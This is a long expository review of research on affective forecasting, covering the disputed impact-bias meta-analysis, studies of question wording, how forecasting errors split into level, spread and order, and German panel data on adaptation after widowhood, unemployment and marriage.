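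| Question about experience | Number of studies | Average overestimate (*g*) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general, after a delay | 50 | 0.80 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| About the event, after a delay | 7 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 0.78 |
| In general, immediately | 20 | 0.16 | −0.03 to 0.36 |
| About the event, immediately | 7 | −0.01 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

The standard procedure gives by far the largest error. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other kinds of study did not show a bias on average, because none of their averages differed significantly from zero. But the seven studies that asked specific questions after a delay are too few to support that conclusion. The interval for their average error runs from slightly below zero to 0.78, so it is equally compatible with no error and with an error as large as the standard procedure's.

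The studies differed in more than wording. Researchers who ask immediately after an event tend to study laboratory games and purchases, while those who ask later more often study elections or break-ups. Levine and colleagues saw no systematic differences of this kind when they reviewed the studies, but they rightly put more weight on their experiments, which kept the event the same.

### Could missing studies have inflated the average?

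To check whether studies that found accurate forecasts had gone unpublished, Levine and colleagues plotted each study's effect against the study's size. Results vary more among small studies than large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, part of one side would be empty, but the funnel looked symmetrical.

They also used trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies to balance any lopsidedness and recalculates the average. The average stayed at 0.60, which does not match the 0.55 that the paper gives as its overall result. Finally, they calculated that it would take 719 unpublished studies with null results to make the overall effect no longer statistically significant.

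The last figure has little bearing on the dispute, because both sides accept that people overestimate something. They disagree about how much. If every study counted equally, about 30 missing studies with an average effect of zero would lower the average effect in the 50 general-and-delayed studies from 0.80 to 0.50.

The funnel plot is hard to interpret when effects really differ between studies, as they clearly do here. Publication bias can itself make results look more varied, as Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) explains, so standard methods struggle to separate bias from real differences. Researchers may also have tried several analyses and reported the one that gave a significant result (p-hacking). This too distorts both the average effect and the apparent variation, according to *The Impact of Publication Bias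 and Single and Combined p-Hacking Practices*.

Levine's team ran these checks on all the studies together, but their main claim concerns differences between the four groups, and publication bias could have affected one group more than another. Studies that found accurate predictions may also have been less attractive to publish. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that 66 percent of the articles in two meta-analyses of this field focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" and "failure" in their titles. So it would be reasonable to treat 0.80 as more likely too high than too low, although nobody can say by how much.

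### Wilson and Gilbert reply

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert argued that their critics had left out studies that contradicted the claim, misclassified others, averaged across conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded results. They also thought the new experiments could be explained in other ways.

The complaint about averaging is strong. Some studies included conditions designed to shrink or reverse the bias, and counting them makes ordinary forecasts look better than they are. When Wilson and Gilbert removed these conditions, the average for specific questions after a delay rose from 0.37 to 0.53 and became statistically significant. Levine and colleagues replied in 2013 that significance is unstable with only seven studies. That is true, but in 2012 they had relied on the lack of significance in the same seven studies to say that those studies showed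 no bias.

The argument over miscoding produced a bigger change. Wilson and Gilbert arrived at different figures for four of the seven studies that asked about the event immediately, which raised the average from −0.01 to 0.50. Without the most disputed studies, their average was 0.35.

In the spring-break study, one of those in dispute, students overestimated both their pleasant and their unpleasant emotions. The meta-analysis lists this result as 0.00, apparently because it treats a holiday as a good event. Expecting too much irritation would then count as underestimating how good the holiday would be, which cancels out the overestimate of pleasure. Wilson and Gilbert counted both errors as overestimates. Levine and colleagues object that this way of counting, applied consistently, would reverse the bias in many of Wilson and Gilbert's own landmark studies. For example, people who expect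 to be less happy after a break-up than they turn out to be would count as underestimating.

Either rule can be defended, depending on the aim. Opposite errors should cancel if the aim is to know whether the holiday would be better or worse overall than expected. But these students got both halves wrong, so a score of zero is misleading about whether they foresaw what the holiday would feel like.

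Levine and colleagues fairly object that Wilson and Gilbert recoded particular studies without setting out rules and applying them to all 84, which leaves room to change only the inconvenient ones. In their counter-reply, they also applied all the recodings except those for the two articles they dispute most. In the main comparison, general questions asked after a delay still produced a larger error than specific questions asked immediately (*p* = 0.03).

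### How long is "immediately"?

In the experiment with the news story about a child's death, even a two-minute pause greatly increased the overestimate. This was the answer to Wilson and Gilbert's objection that it made no sense to treat such a short pause as a delay, since people would obviously still be thinking about what had just happened.

This result justifies separating immediate reports from slightly later ones. But if people predict their feelings well only for the first few moments, they still mispredict nearly all of what follows, which makes it hard to call their forecasts accurate. And because the experiment varied the timing of the question but not its wording, it cannot show that the later readers would have seemed accurate if they had been asked specifically about the story.

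Immediate reports do not always match forecasts either. In *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases*, participants predicted their reactions to several scenarios and then went through them in virtual reality. They expected the scenarios to be more arousing, and more pleasant or unpleasant, than they reported finding them. A pilot study cannot outweigh the experiments on wording, but it is a reason not to assume that people generally forecast their immediate feelings accurately.

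Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that Levine's team had cause and effect reversed. People who expect an event to affect them strongly might make an extreme forecast first, and then say that the question must have been about the event. Levine and colleagues went back to their data and found that students who rated the election as more important were not significantly more likely to misread the question, and nor were students who made more extreme forecasts of how they would feel about a bad grade. If the extra questions before the exam worked by reducing focalism, they should also have made students expect to think about their grades less, but they did not. These checks count against Wilson and Gilbert's explanation, though some used only about 80 to 100 students and could easily have missed a weak link.

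The counter-reply concludes that the impact bias is "both dead and alive", meaning that people don't show it when predicting how intensely they will feel about an event, but do when predicting how the event will affect their feelings in general. The first claim is too strong given the recalculated averages, but the second has held up well.

### Intensity, frequency and mood

In *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) later asked people three clearer questions: how intensely they would feel about an event, how often they would feel that way, and how the event would affect their mood. For comparison, they also asked the usual, ambiguous question about feelings in general. They posted their general approach and hypotheses online before collecting the data.

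The researchers followed 643 students who were waiting for exam grades and 706 people through the 2016 US presidential election. Some of the election scales had more points than others, so the table gives each average overestimate as a percentage of its scale's range.

| What people forecast | Exam, two days after the grade | Election, average of two later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general (the usual question) | 25.3 | 20.3 |
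| Intensity of feeling about the event | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Frequency of feeling about the event | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Effect on mood | 6.9 | 12.5 |

People were best at predicting intensity, though the students' small overestimate was statistically significant. Errors in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the averages, since the election figure combines people who welcomed Trump's victory with people who dreaded it. Still, the contrast between intensity and frequency appeared in both studies, and their samples were much larger than those of 1998.

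The mood results need more care because the two studies measured different things. The students judged how much the grade had affected their mood. People may not be good at working out what has caused their mood, so this shows only that forecasts were higher than later judgements. The voters estimated how much of the day they had spent in a happy, angry or scared mood, whatever the reason, which is closer to what most people mean by wellbeing.

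A few days after the election, voters had overestimated how much of the day they would spend in the relevant mood by about 8 percentage points. Three weeks after it, the overestimate was about 18 points, but the error in forecasts of intensity had not grown significantly. We would expect this if people foresee their reaction to an event fairly well but not how quickly the rest of life will take their attention from it. The finding may not apply to all voters, because Lench and colleagues excluded 313 people who thought that either candidate's victory would be bad.

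Elections may also be an unusually easy place to find this error, because when an event hardly changes overall wellbeing, any forecast of a substantial change will be too large. Stavrova et al. (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, note that some earlier studies found lower wellbeing among the losing side after an election, while others found little change.

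Lench and colleagues also reused the 1998 job-rejection procedure to test one cause of the error. They told 118 students that a panel had unanimously turned them down for a study paying $40. For the next ten minutes, some students wrote about the rejection, some described their plans for the following day, and the rest relaxed. Those who described their plans had overestimated how often they would feel unhappy by 0.40 points on a nine-point scale. Those who wrote about the rejection had, if anything, slightly underestimated it. These two groups differed significantly in their errors about frequency, but the writing task had no significant effect on errors about intensity or mood.

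This is good evidence that focalism causes errors in forecasts of frequency, because the researchers changed how much people thought about the event and the error changed with it. The study is the closest later use of the 1998 procedure, but it doesn't test immune neglect, because everyone faced the unanimous panel and nobody had an unfair judge to blame.

### How much error is left

The clearer questions give a rough idea of how much the standard procedure exaggerates the error. In the first exam study, adding the extra questions reduced the error among students who did badly to about a third of its usual size. In the later exam study, the error for mood was a little over a quarter of the error on the usual question, and in the 2016 election it was about 60 percent. These proportions come from different measures and should not be averaged, but they all suggest that people do overestimate,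 by considerably less than researchers first reported.

Moeck and colleagues asked people to forecast their feelings for the whole of the next day without first having them imagine an event, so there was no event to confuse with overall mood. They reported that the errors "were small", but the errors did not disappear, so wording cannot be the only cause.

Levine and colleagues think that accurately predicting how intense a feeling will be deserves more credit, because many decisions rightly depend on how strong the feeling would be at its worst. Years after losing a child, parents may be about as happy from day to day as they were before, and feel terrible distress only when they think about the death. It would be absurd to tell them that, because their everyday happiness has recovered, they needn't worry about their other children playing in traffic.

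The example shows that average mood is a poor guide to what people have reason to avoid. But a system built to promote wellbeing mostly deals with less terrible choices, such as whether a better-paid job or a new hobby would improve someone's life, and in those cases the effect on the rest of the week matters a lot. On present evidence, such a system has little reason to correct a user who says a bad exam result will hurt, but somewhat more reason to doubt her if she says it will spoil the whole month.

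## Errors about how much and errors about which is better

Clearer questions reduce the error in people's forecasts but don't remove it. The remaining error can lead to bad choices when it changes how people rank their options. A diner who overrates every restaurant in town by two points has poor absolute accuracy, but she will still book the best one. If she is instead right on average but confuses good restaurants with bad ones, she has poor relative accuracy and will often book the wrong one.

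### Three parts of an error

Suppose someone forecasts several experiences and later rates each of them. Square the gap between each forecast and its rating, average the squares, and the result is the mean squared error, a standard measure of how far predictions miss. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, prove that it always splits into three parts:

*mean squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of the standard deviations) × (1 − r)*

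Their paper is about training machine-learning models, but the formula holds for any set of predictions, including a person's guesses about her own feelings.

The difference in means is the error in level, which arises when forecasts run too high or too low on average. The difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely numbers scatter around their average, is the error in spread. If forecasts are more spread out than experiences, the person expects the options to differ more than they do. The last part is the error in order, which disappears only when the correlation *r* is 1. The correlation is 1 when forecasts rise in a straight line with experiences, 0 when the two have no linear relationship and −1 when forecasts fall in a straight line as experiences rise.

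The impact bias can appear as an error in level or in spread. If everyone in a study faces a bad event, overestimating the misery it will cause is an error in level. If a study mixes good and bad events on one scale, people who exaggerate the effects of both may predict the average correctly but greatly overestimate the spread.

Three small examples show how differently the parts affect a choice between two options:

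| Kind of mistake | Forecasts | Experiences | Level | Spread | Order | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both too high | 9 and 7 | 7 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference exaggerated | 9 and 5 | 7 and 5.5 | 0.5625 | 1.5625 | 0 | 2.125 |
| Order reversed | 7 and 5 | 5 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A designer who knows only the size of a user's forecasting errors can't tell whether the user chooses badly. Suppose one user forecasts wellbeing scores of 9 and 7 for two options that would actually give 7 and 5. Both forecasts are two points too high, but the user still picks the better option. If another user forecasts 7 and 5 for options that would give 5 and 7, the errors average zero, but the user picks the worse option. The mean squared error is 4 in both cases.

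Exaggerating a difference can also do harm, even when the order is right. In the middle example, the person expects the better option to give her 4 points more than the other, and it gives her 1.5 more. Suppose it also takes extra money and trouble, which she values at 2 points. She expects a net gain of 2 points and ends up with a net loss of 0.5. Yet the correlation between her forecasts and her experiences is perfect because, as Yan and colleagues show, multiplying every forecast by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the correlation.

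So a high correlation is good evidence that people can rank things, but it can't show that they know how much better one thing is than another. A ranking is enough to choose between two holidays at the same price, but not to decide whether the better one is worth paying double for.

### What a correlation of 0.28 is worth

Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling, psychologists at the University of Texas at Austin, made the best-known case for separating the two kinds of accuracy. Their 2012 meta-analysis reanalysed the raw data from 16 studies in 11 articles, with 1,074 participants in total. They included only studies in which the same people predicted their feelings about an event and later reported them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* This rule excludes the 1998 break-up and tenure studies, which compared some people's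 forecasts with other people's reported feelings.

Doré, Meksin and colleagues (2016) report in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* that the average correlation between forecast and experience was 0.28. People who expected to feel worse than others did tend to feel worse. Gosling's own conclusion was that people are bad at forecasting in some ways and not in others. Later researchers have described the result more generously, and Moeck and colleagues say it shows that forecasts are "accurate in relative terms".

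A correlation of 0.28 between forecasts and feelings is too weak for the forecasts to be called "accurate". Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, which here is about 8 percent. If forecasts and feelings both follow bell curves, then of two people picked at random, the one with the gloomier forecast will feel worse about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

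Gosling suggested that an HIV clinic could use relative accuracy to decide which clients most need a counsellor on hand when they get their results. If the clinic picked the fifth of its clients who expect to be most upset, it would reach about 32 percent of the fifth who turn out to be most upset, on the same bell-curve assumption. Picking clients at random would reach 20 percent. The improvement is worth asking one question for, but the clinic would still miss about two thirds of the most upset clients.

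The correlation of 0.28 may understate what people know. Ratings of feeling are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. The correlation also compares people facing the same event, so to do well, each person must foresee how her reaction will differ from everyone else's and use the numbers on the scale as they do. A woman may know that she prefers the sea to the mountains without knowing whether she enjoys the sea more than her neighbour does. But the correlation can also overstate what people know, because someone who habitually gives extreme answers will give them both before and after the event, which raises the correlation without any foresight.

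Ranking experiences correctly is also sometimes too easy to show much about how well people predict. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a study of how happy people expect food to make them, points out that people can usually tell whether eating sushi will be pleasant or disgusting. A recommender system seldom needs help with that. It needs to predict which of two decent restaurants the user will like more. A study that includes both very pleasant and very unpleasant experiences can find a high correlation between predicted and actual enjoyment even if people are very bad at such fine distinctions.

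The long dispute over the impact bias concerns the smaller part of the error in this decomposition. Doré and colleagues summarise the earlier literature with an average overestimate of 0.55 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.28. If forecasts and experiences are equally spread out, the error in level makes up about a sixth of the mean squared error, and the rest comes from the weak correlation. This fraction is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies. Forecasters aren't to blame for all of the remaining error, since it includes noisy ratings and events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a migraine on the day of a party. But a system that corrected everyone's forecasts by the average bias would leave most of the error uncorrected.

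### Events that people can see coming

Some studies find much higher correlations. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, recruited people in the main hall of a university hospital and randomly assigned them to name a pleasant or an unpleasant event in their own lives that was practically certain to happen in about four weeks. The events included signing for a new home, dinner at a mother-in-law's house, and having to tell relatives about a bad diagnosis. People predicted how they would feel shortly afterwards, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good), and the researchers telephoned them within eight hours of the event.

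Among the 295 people in the final sample, forecasts and feelings correlated at 0.70. Part of that correlation comes from mixing pleasant and unpleasant events. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a correlation of about 0.6 within each kind of event, which is still high.

The errors in level only partly fit the impact bias. People felt better than they had predicted after unpleasant events (6.51 against 5.72), as the bias implies, but they also felt slightly better than predicted after pleasant ones (8.29 against 8.01). The average for unpleasant events was above the middle of the scale, possibly because the researchers asked about feelings after the event, when many people must have been glad it was over.

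Doré and colleagues found similar accuracy over much longer periods. In the week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 2,117 Americans completed a survey, and 202 of them also completed surveys in 2002, 2004 and 2011. Each time, they rated on five-point scales how much sadness, fear, anger, confusion, shock and frustration they felt about the attacks. In the first three surveys, they also predicted how strong these feelings would be around the time of the next survey.

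| Forecast made | Feelings reported | Average error for sadness, fear and anger | Slope for overall negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2002 | −0.13 | 0.61 |
| 2002 | 2004 | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.68 |
| 2004 | 2011 | +0.16 | 0.84 |

A slope of 0.61 means that people who forecast one point higher than others later rated their feelings 0.61 of a point higher on average. Across all the surveys, the standardised relationship between forecast and feeling, which can be read much like a correlation, was 0.57, twice Mathieu and Gosling's average.

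People also foresaw how their feelings would change. In 2001 they felt about as much fear as anger, but they predicted that a year later their anter would exceed their fear by 0.50 points. The actual difference was 0.52. They were also about right on how much their negative feelings would fade, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always underestimate how well they recover.

It would be a mistake to generalise from this to events that haven't happened yet, because the attacks were over before anyone made a forecast and people could start from what they already felt. Current and remembered feelings accounted for a bit less than half of the link between forecast and outcome. Existing feelings probably also helped the seven-year forecasts do best, since by 2004 people had lived with the attacks for three years and their feelings had barely changed since 2002.

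The predictions also covered only how people would feel about the attacks, not how happy they would be in 2011. Only about a tenth of the original participants completed all four surveys. They resembled those who dropped out after the first survey in age, politics, religion and several other respects, but people willing to fill in a 17-page questionnaire four times in a decade may have unusually steady feelings about its subject.

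### Tomorrow and next week

Most choices that a recommender or assistant could influence concern ordinary days. Moeck and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy there. Their first study is the one in which 209 Australian adults forecast each evening how they would feel the next day. Before it began, participants also forecast their feelings for the week as a whole. The researchers averaged ratings of peaceful, relaxed, excited and enthusiastic into a score for good feelings, and ratings of sad, dull, anxious and irritated into one for bad feelings, each from 0 to 100. (The weekly forecasts used half of these emotions, but matching the scales did not change the findings.)

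| Forecast | Compared with | Average error in points | Slope within a person | Slope between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feelings tomorrow | Ratings during the day | +3.3 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Good feelings tomorrow | Rating at the end of that day | +2.1 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Bad feelings tomorrow | Ratings during the day | +5.7 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Bad feelings tomorrow | Rating at the end of that day | −0.2 (not significant) | 0.27 | 0.92 |
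| Good feelings next week | Ratings during the week | +3.3 | | 0.43 |
| Good feelings next week | Rating at the end of the week | −2.2 (not significant) | | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Bad feelings next week | Ratings during the week | +16.0 | | 0.40 |
| Bad feelings next week | Rating at the end of the week | +8.1 | | −0.01 (not significant) |

The slopes between people are high for daily forecasts. A person whose forecasts of good feeling were typically 10 points above other people's also felt 8 or 9 points better than others did, so cheerful people evidently know that they are cheerful. In *Personality Neglect*, by contrast, students ignored their general level of happiness when they predicted how they would feel two weeks after getting their grades. Perhaps people remember what they are usually like when they think about an ordinary day, but forget it when they think about a striking event.

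But the slope within a person, which is the relevant one for deciding what to do tomorrow, is much lower. When people forecast a day 10 points better than usual, it turned out only about 3 points better. This result held when the researchers controlled for how people felt on the evening of the forecast, so it was not just because people projected their present mood onto the next day. Given the published spreads, the slopes for end-of-day ratings correspond to correlations of roughly 0.32 for good feelings and 0.25 for bad ones. The forecasts therefore account for between 6 and 10 percent of the variation, much as in Mathieu and Gosling's studies.

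Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are "reasonably accurate" and that their errors in level were small. That fairly describes the average error in the daily forecasts, but individual forecasts missed by far more. A calculation from the published figures suggests that a typical forecast of good feelings was about 15 points above or below the end-of-day rating, even though the average error was only 2 points. Someone who forecast her own average every evening would have missed by only 11 or 12 points.

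People's considered forecasts can do worse than a constant because the forecasts went up and down from day to day about as much as feelings did, but mostly not at the same times. A constant avoids those misses, but it is useless for choosing between days because it ranks them all the same. Moving each forecast about two thirds of the way towards the person's average works better, because it keeps her ranking of the days and reduces the typical miss to about 11 points.

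The weekly forecasts are harder to call accurate. People overestimated their bad feelings by 16 points compared with ratings made during the week, a large difference by the usual convention (0.89 standard deviations). Their forecasts also didn't predict who would remember having a bad week. Moeck and colleagues suggest that missing data may be the reason, since a programming error left only 157 people in that analysis. But the plausible range for the slope, −0.15 to 0.13, is well below the 0.40 found with ratings made during the week, so the smaller sample alone doesn't convincingly explain this. The result differs so much from the daily ones that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

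The averages also hide differences between emotions. People overestimated how excited and enthusiastic they would be the next day, but not how relaxed or peaceful. A system that measured only "positive feelings" would miss this, and might wrongly discount a user's prediction that a quiet evening will be restful.

The second study, about the event people were least looking forward to each day, followed 69 local college students and Stanford alumni for two weeks. They made their forecasts in the morning and reported their feelings in the evening. The average errors were about 0.15 of a point on the five-point scale, under the limit of 0.25 that the researchers had set in advance for a small error. But the bad feelings people reported were mild, averaging 1.71 where 1 means none at all, so an overestimate of 0.16 is more than a fifth of the reported feeling. For boredom and anxiety, the overestimate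 was about twice as large, which is above the researchers' limit.

People ranked these events more accurately than they had ranked whole days. The within-person slopes were 0.61 for good feelings and 0.48 for bad ones, both corresponding to correlations of just under 0.5. This makes sense, because someone picturing a particular meeting or dental appointment has more information than someone picturing "tomorrow". But the evening survey may have helped a little by reminding people of their forecasts, since it showed them their own description of the event and asked whether it had gone as expected before they rated their feelings.

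*“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, a study of scheduled activities, also found mixed accuracy. Forecasts were within half a point of what people felt 62 percent of the time for good feelings overall and 71 percent for bad feelings, but only 45 percent for happiness on its own.

Under the same bell-curve assumption, a person whose predictions have a correlation of 0.32 with how she later feels will correctly predict which of two days will be better about 60 percent of the time. With a correlation of just under 0.5, as with the dreaded events, she will be right about two times in three. The bigger the difference she expects, the more likely she is to be right.

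These slopes also suggest that the earlier example of an exaggerated difference, in which a forecast gain of 4 points shrank to 1.5, was plausible. With the slopes for whole days, a forecast gain of 4 points would yield between 1 and 1.2 on average. But a person choosing between two options, such as a concert and a film, may know more about how they differ than about how Tuesday will differ from Wednesday. Neither study asked people to forecast two options and then try both, so the studies offer only indirect evidence about whether users pick the right one.

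### Feelings at the time and feelings remembered

The daily forecasts of bad feelings were too high only when compared with ratings made during the day, which averaged 23.7. The forecasts and the end-of-day ratings both averaged about 29.5.

In the spring-break study by Wirtz and colleagues, students both predicted and remembered stronger emotions than they reported during the holiday. Their forecasts and memories were each at least 0.6 standard deviations above the holiday ratings for pleasant emotion and at least 0.5 above for unpleasant emotion. Their memories therefore gave them little reason to think their forecasts had been exaggerated.

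Forecasts and memories probably agree because people make them in similar ways. In both, people reduce a long stretch of time to one number and give little weight to the uneventful hours. Suppose a woman rates her anxiety nine times in a day, eight times at 10 out of 100 and once, just before a job interview, at 90. Her average is about 19. Asked that evening how anxious she felt "overall", she might reasonably say 40, because the interview was what mattered that day. If she had forecast 40 the night before, her forecast would be exactly right compared with her evening answer, but more than 20 points too high compared with her average.

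Earlier experiments that Wirtz and colleagues describe found that memories of an experience depend mainly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. Expectations can also affect memories directly, as they seem to have done for the spring-break students. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, propose that consumers need advice on spending their money enjoyably because their expectations, choices and memories are consistent with one another, and so they rarely notice that the experience itself was different.

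If that is right, close agreement between forecasts and memories is weak evidence that people forecast well, since both could contain the same mistake. Memory may still be a good measure, because people live with their memories of a holiday for much longer than the holiday lasts. The woman who says 40 is judging how her day went, not misremembering it, and an average of nine ratings is a poor substitute for that judgment. Moeck and colleagues give sensible advice for narrower purposes. Researchers who want to know what a commute feels like should ask people during the commute.

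For a wellbeing-promoting system, the choice of measure matters most for correcting the level of a forecast. Responses to notifications during the day would show that users expect too much bad feeling tomorrow, while an evening diary would show no average error in those forecasts. Both would show that users slightly overestimate their good feelings. The choice matters much less for ranking a user's days. The slopes within a person were 0.26 and 0.31 for good feelings and 0.25 and 0.27 for bad ones, so people predicted which days would be better about equally well by either measure.

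People's ratings during two experiences and their memories afterwards can still rank the two differently. In a laboratory experiment that Wirtz and colleagues describe, people held a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. They were more willing to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful, although they had rated the other one less painful at the time. Their preference didn't change after the researchers explained the difference. A system that ranked the trials by pain at the time would have recommended the one these people didn't want, and better predictions wouldn't have settled whether the system or the people were right.

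## Failing to foresee adaptation after major life events

Most of the forecasts discussed so far covered days or weeks. Someone deciding whether to marry or leave a job has to predict how they will feel years later, after much more time to adapt. If they correctly foresee the first year's grief or delight but assume it will last, they may be badly wrong about the fifth year.

The best evidence on this comes from panel surveys, in which researchers question the same people year after year. Since 1984, interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel have asked every year, "How satisfied are you with your life, all things considered?" Between 1991 and 2004 they followed it with "And how do you think you will feel in five years?" People answered both questions on a scale from 0 to 10.

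Neither question mentions an event, which largely avoids the dispute about wording. A widow has little reason to read the second question as being about her husband's death rather than her life as a whole. If her forecast is too gloomy because his death is still on her mind, the error is due to focalism rather than a misreading of the question.

### Five years after a death, a lost job or a wedding

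Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, used these answers to study widowhood, unemployment, disability, marriage, separation and divorce. They compared the forecast each person made at the first interview after the event with that person's satisfaction five years later.

The raw averages would exaggerate the error. Newly widowed people forecast 5.80, on average, and five years after the death the average was 6.84. But many of them were old, and older people tend to be gloomy about the future even when nobody has died. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore compared each person with themselves. They estimated how far the event had moved people's forecasts from their usual forecasts, and how far satisfaction five years later was from its usual level. "Usual" here means more than three years before the event. The error is then

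*error = (forecast after the event − usual forecast) − (satisfaction five years later − usual satisfaction)*.

For widowhood this is −0.617 − 0.017, or −0.634 points. If someone is always too cheerful or too gloomy by the same amount, that bias cancels out and adds nothing to the error. The estimates also adjust for age, region and calendar year.

| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Satisfaction five years later | Error |
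|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowhood | −1.241 | −0.617 | +0.017 | −0.634 |
| Unemployment | −0.818 | −0.375 | −0.161 | −0.214 |
| Disability | −0.648 | −0.491 | −0.291 | −0.200 |
| Marriage | +0.345 | +0.202 | +0.069 | +0.134 |
| Separation | −0.598 | +0.045 | −0.001 | +0.046 |
| Divorce | −0.266 | +0.104 | −0.035 | +0.139 |

Widowed people expected only about half of the recovery they later made. Newly unemployed people foresaw about two-thirds of their later adjustment, and newly disabled people foresaw a little under half.

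Apart from widowhood, these errors are small. Life satisfaction in the widowhood sample had a standard deviation of 1.757, so the widowed underestimated their future life satisfaction by about 0.36 standard deviations. The errors for unemployment, disability and marriage are between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis by Levine and colleagues, the average error under the usual laboratory procedure was 0.80. The difference is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the German forecasters had already lived with the event for up to a year.

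The widowhood analysis compares forecasts from 564 newly widowed people with outcomes from 358 interviews five to six years after the death. The full sample is much larger, at 183,532 yearly interviews, but most of these are with people who never lost a spouse and are used mainly to show how satisfaction changes with age and from year to year.

The results for widowhood and unemployment barely change when Odermatt and Stutzer keep only people who gave both a forecast and a later report. They need this check because the people hit hardest by an event may be the most likely to leave the survey, which would make the remaining group look too pessimistic. The evidence on disability and marriage is weaker, because the prediction errors for both have p-values between 0.05 and 0.1, and the error for marriage shrinks to about a third of its size under the same check.

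Since gloomy people may be more likely to lose their jobs, the researchers looked separately at 358 people who became unemployed because their workplace closed, which has little to do with any one worker's outlook. These people were too pessimistic by 0.494 points, more than twice the figure for unemployed people in general.

People filled in about a third of the questionnaires alone, and their errors were similar to those made in interviews or slightly larger. So the errors probably don't arise because, for example, a newly widowed man feels it would be disloyal to tell an interviewer he expects to be fine in five years. In some years, interviewers asked about changes in the family immediately before the satisfaction questions. This made no significant difference to the forecasts either, though it could have reminded people of the death.

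### Why separation and divorce look different

People who had just separated were much less satisfied than usual, but they expected to be back to normal in five years, and on average they were. They clearly did not just repeat their current rating with a small adjustment, which is evidence against the worry that people do so because the survey always asks about the future straight after the present.

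Divorce is harder to study. German law requires couples to live apart for at least a year before divorcing, or at least three years if only one of them wants the divorce. The worst may therefore be over by the time the divorce is final, and the years meant as a normal baseline may include the end of the marriage. Separation and divorce can also make life better or worse, so prediction errors in opposite directions may cancel out.

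The results don't show that these people forecast accurately. The plausible range for the error is roughly −0.19 to 0.28 for separation and −0.12 to 0.39 for divorce, and the direction of the error depends on how the sample is chosen. Writing for OUPblog, the researchers say that life events had less long-term impact than people assumed. That is a fair summary of their results for widowhood and unemployment, but it goes beyond their results for separation and divorce.

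### Getting used to it or finding someone new

If a widow is happier than she predicted, she may have failed to foresee that she would get used to living alone, or that she would remarry. Only the first is a failure to predict adaptation.

The survey did not ask people how likely they thought they were to remarry or find work, so Odermatt and Stutzer look at people whose status did not change for at least five years. Suppose a widow thinks she has a 20 percent chance of remarrying, and she doesn't remarry. If she is still more satisfied than she forecast, the reason can't be that she was too pessimistic about remarrying. Unforeseen adaptation is the obvious candidate.

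People who stayed widowed were too pessimistic by 0.627 points, almost exactly the figure for all widowed people. Those whose disability did not improve were too pessimistic by 0.323. This is fairly strong evidence of unforeseen adaptation, because selecting only people whose circumstances did not improve should make these groups look too optimistic.

The test can't rule out every other change in circumstances. A widow may move closer to her daughter, make new friends, or live with a new partner without marrying him. The most pessimistic people may also be the least likely to remarry, although the researchers looked for signs of this and found none.

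Unemployment is different. People who stayed out of work for five years did not adapt at all, and their forecasts were, if anything, too hopeful. This group is too small for a firm conclusion, but unemployed people's overall pessimism may well come more from underestimating their chances of finding a new job, or how much it would help, than from underestimating how well they would cope without one.

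### What people expected before the wedding

People made all these forecasts after the event. A bride's forecast six months after her wedding can't show whether she expected too much when she decided to marry. Nobody chooses to be widowed, and few choose to be unemployed or disabled. The study therefore provides little direct evidence on whether bad forecasts lead people into bad choices.

The published estimates allow a rough check of forecasts made before marriage. In the year before their wedding, people forecast that their satisfaction in five years would be 0.174 points above its usual level. Five years later, after four to five years of marriage, it was 0.145 points above, so the forecasts were only 0.029 points too high on average. This doesn't prove that engaged people forecast accurately, because the margins of error are wide enough to hide an error as large as the one in forecasts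 made after the wedding, and some of these people may not yet have planned to marry. But it gives no support to the idea that people marry because they overestimate how satisfied marriage will make them.

### Young people, old people and East Germans

Some people mispredict their satisfaction even when nothing dramatic has happened. *Unmet Aspirations as an Explanation for the Age U-shape in Wellbeing* (Schwandt, 2015) compared 132,609 forecasts from the same German survey with the satisfaction those people reported five years later. At 23, people overestimated their future satisfaction by about 0.7 points. The error shrank steadily after 30 and reached zero around 55. At 68, people underestimated their future satisfaction by about 0.3 points.

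Actual satisfaction peaked at about 23, fell until the mid-fifties and rose again until the late sixties. Satisfaction fell among young adults, who had expected it to rise, and rose among people around 60, who had expected no change. The pattern was much the same for men and women and in East and West Germany.

Early deaths could make older people's predictions look too pessimistic, because only those who survive can report that things went well. If this explained the error, the error would be expected to grow after 70, when death rates climb steeply, but Schwandt found that it stayed at about a quarter of a point.

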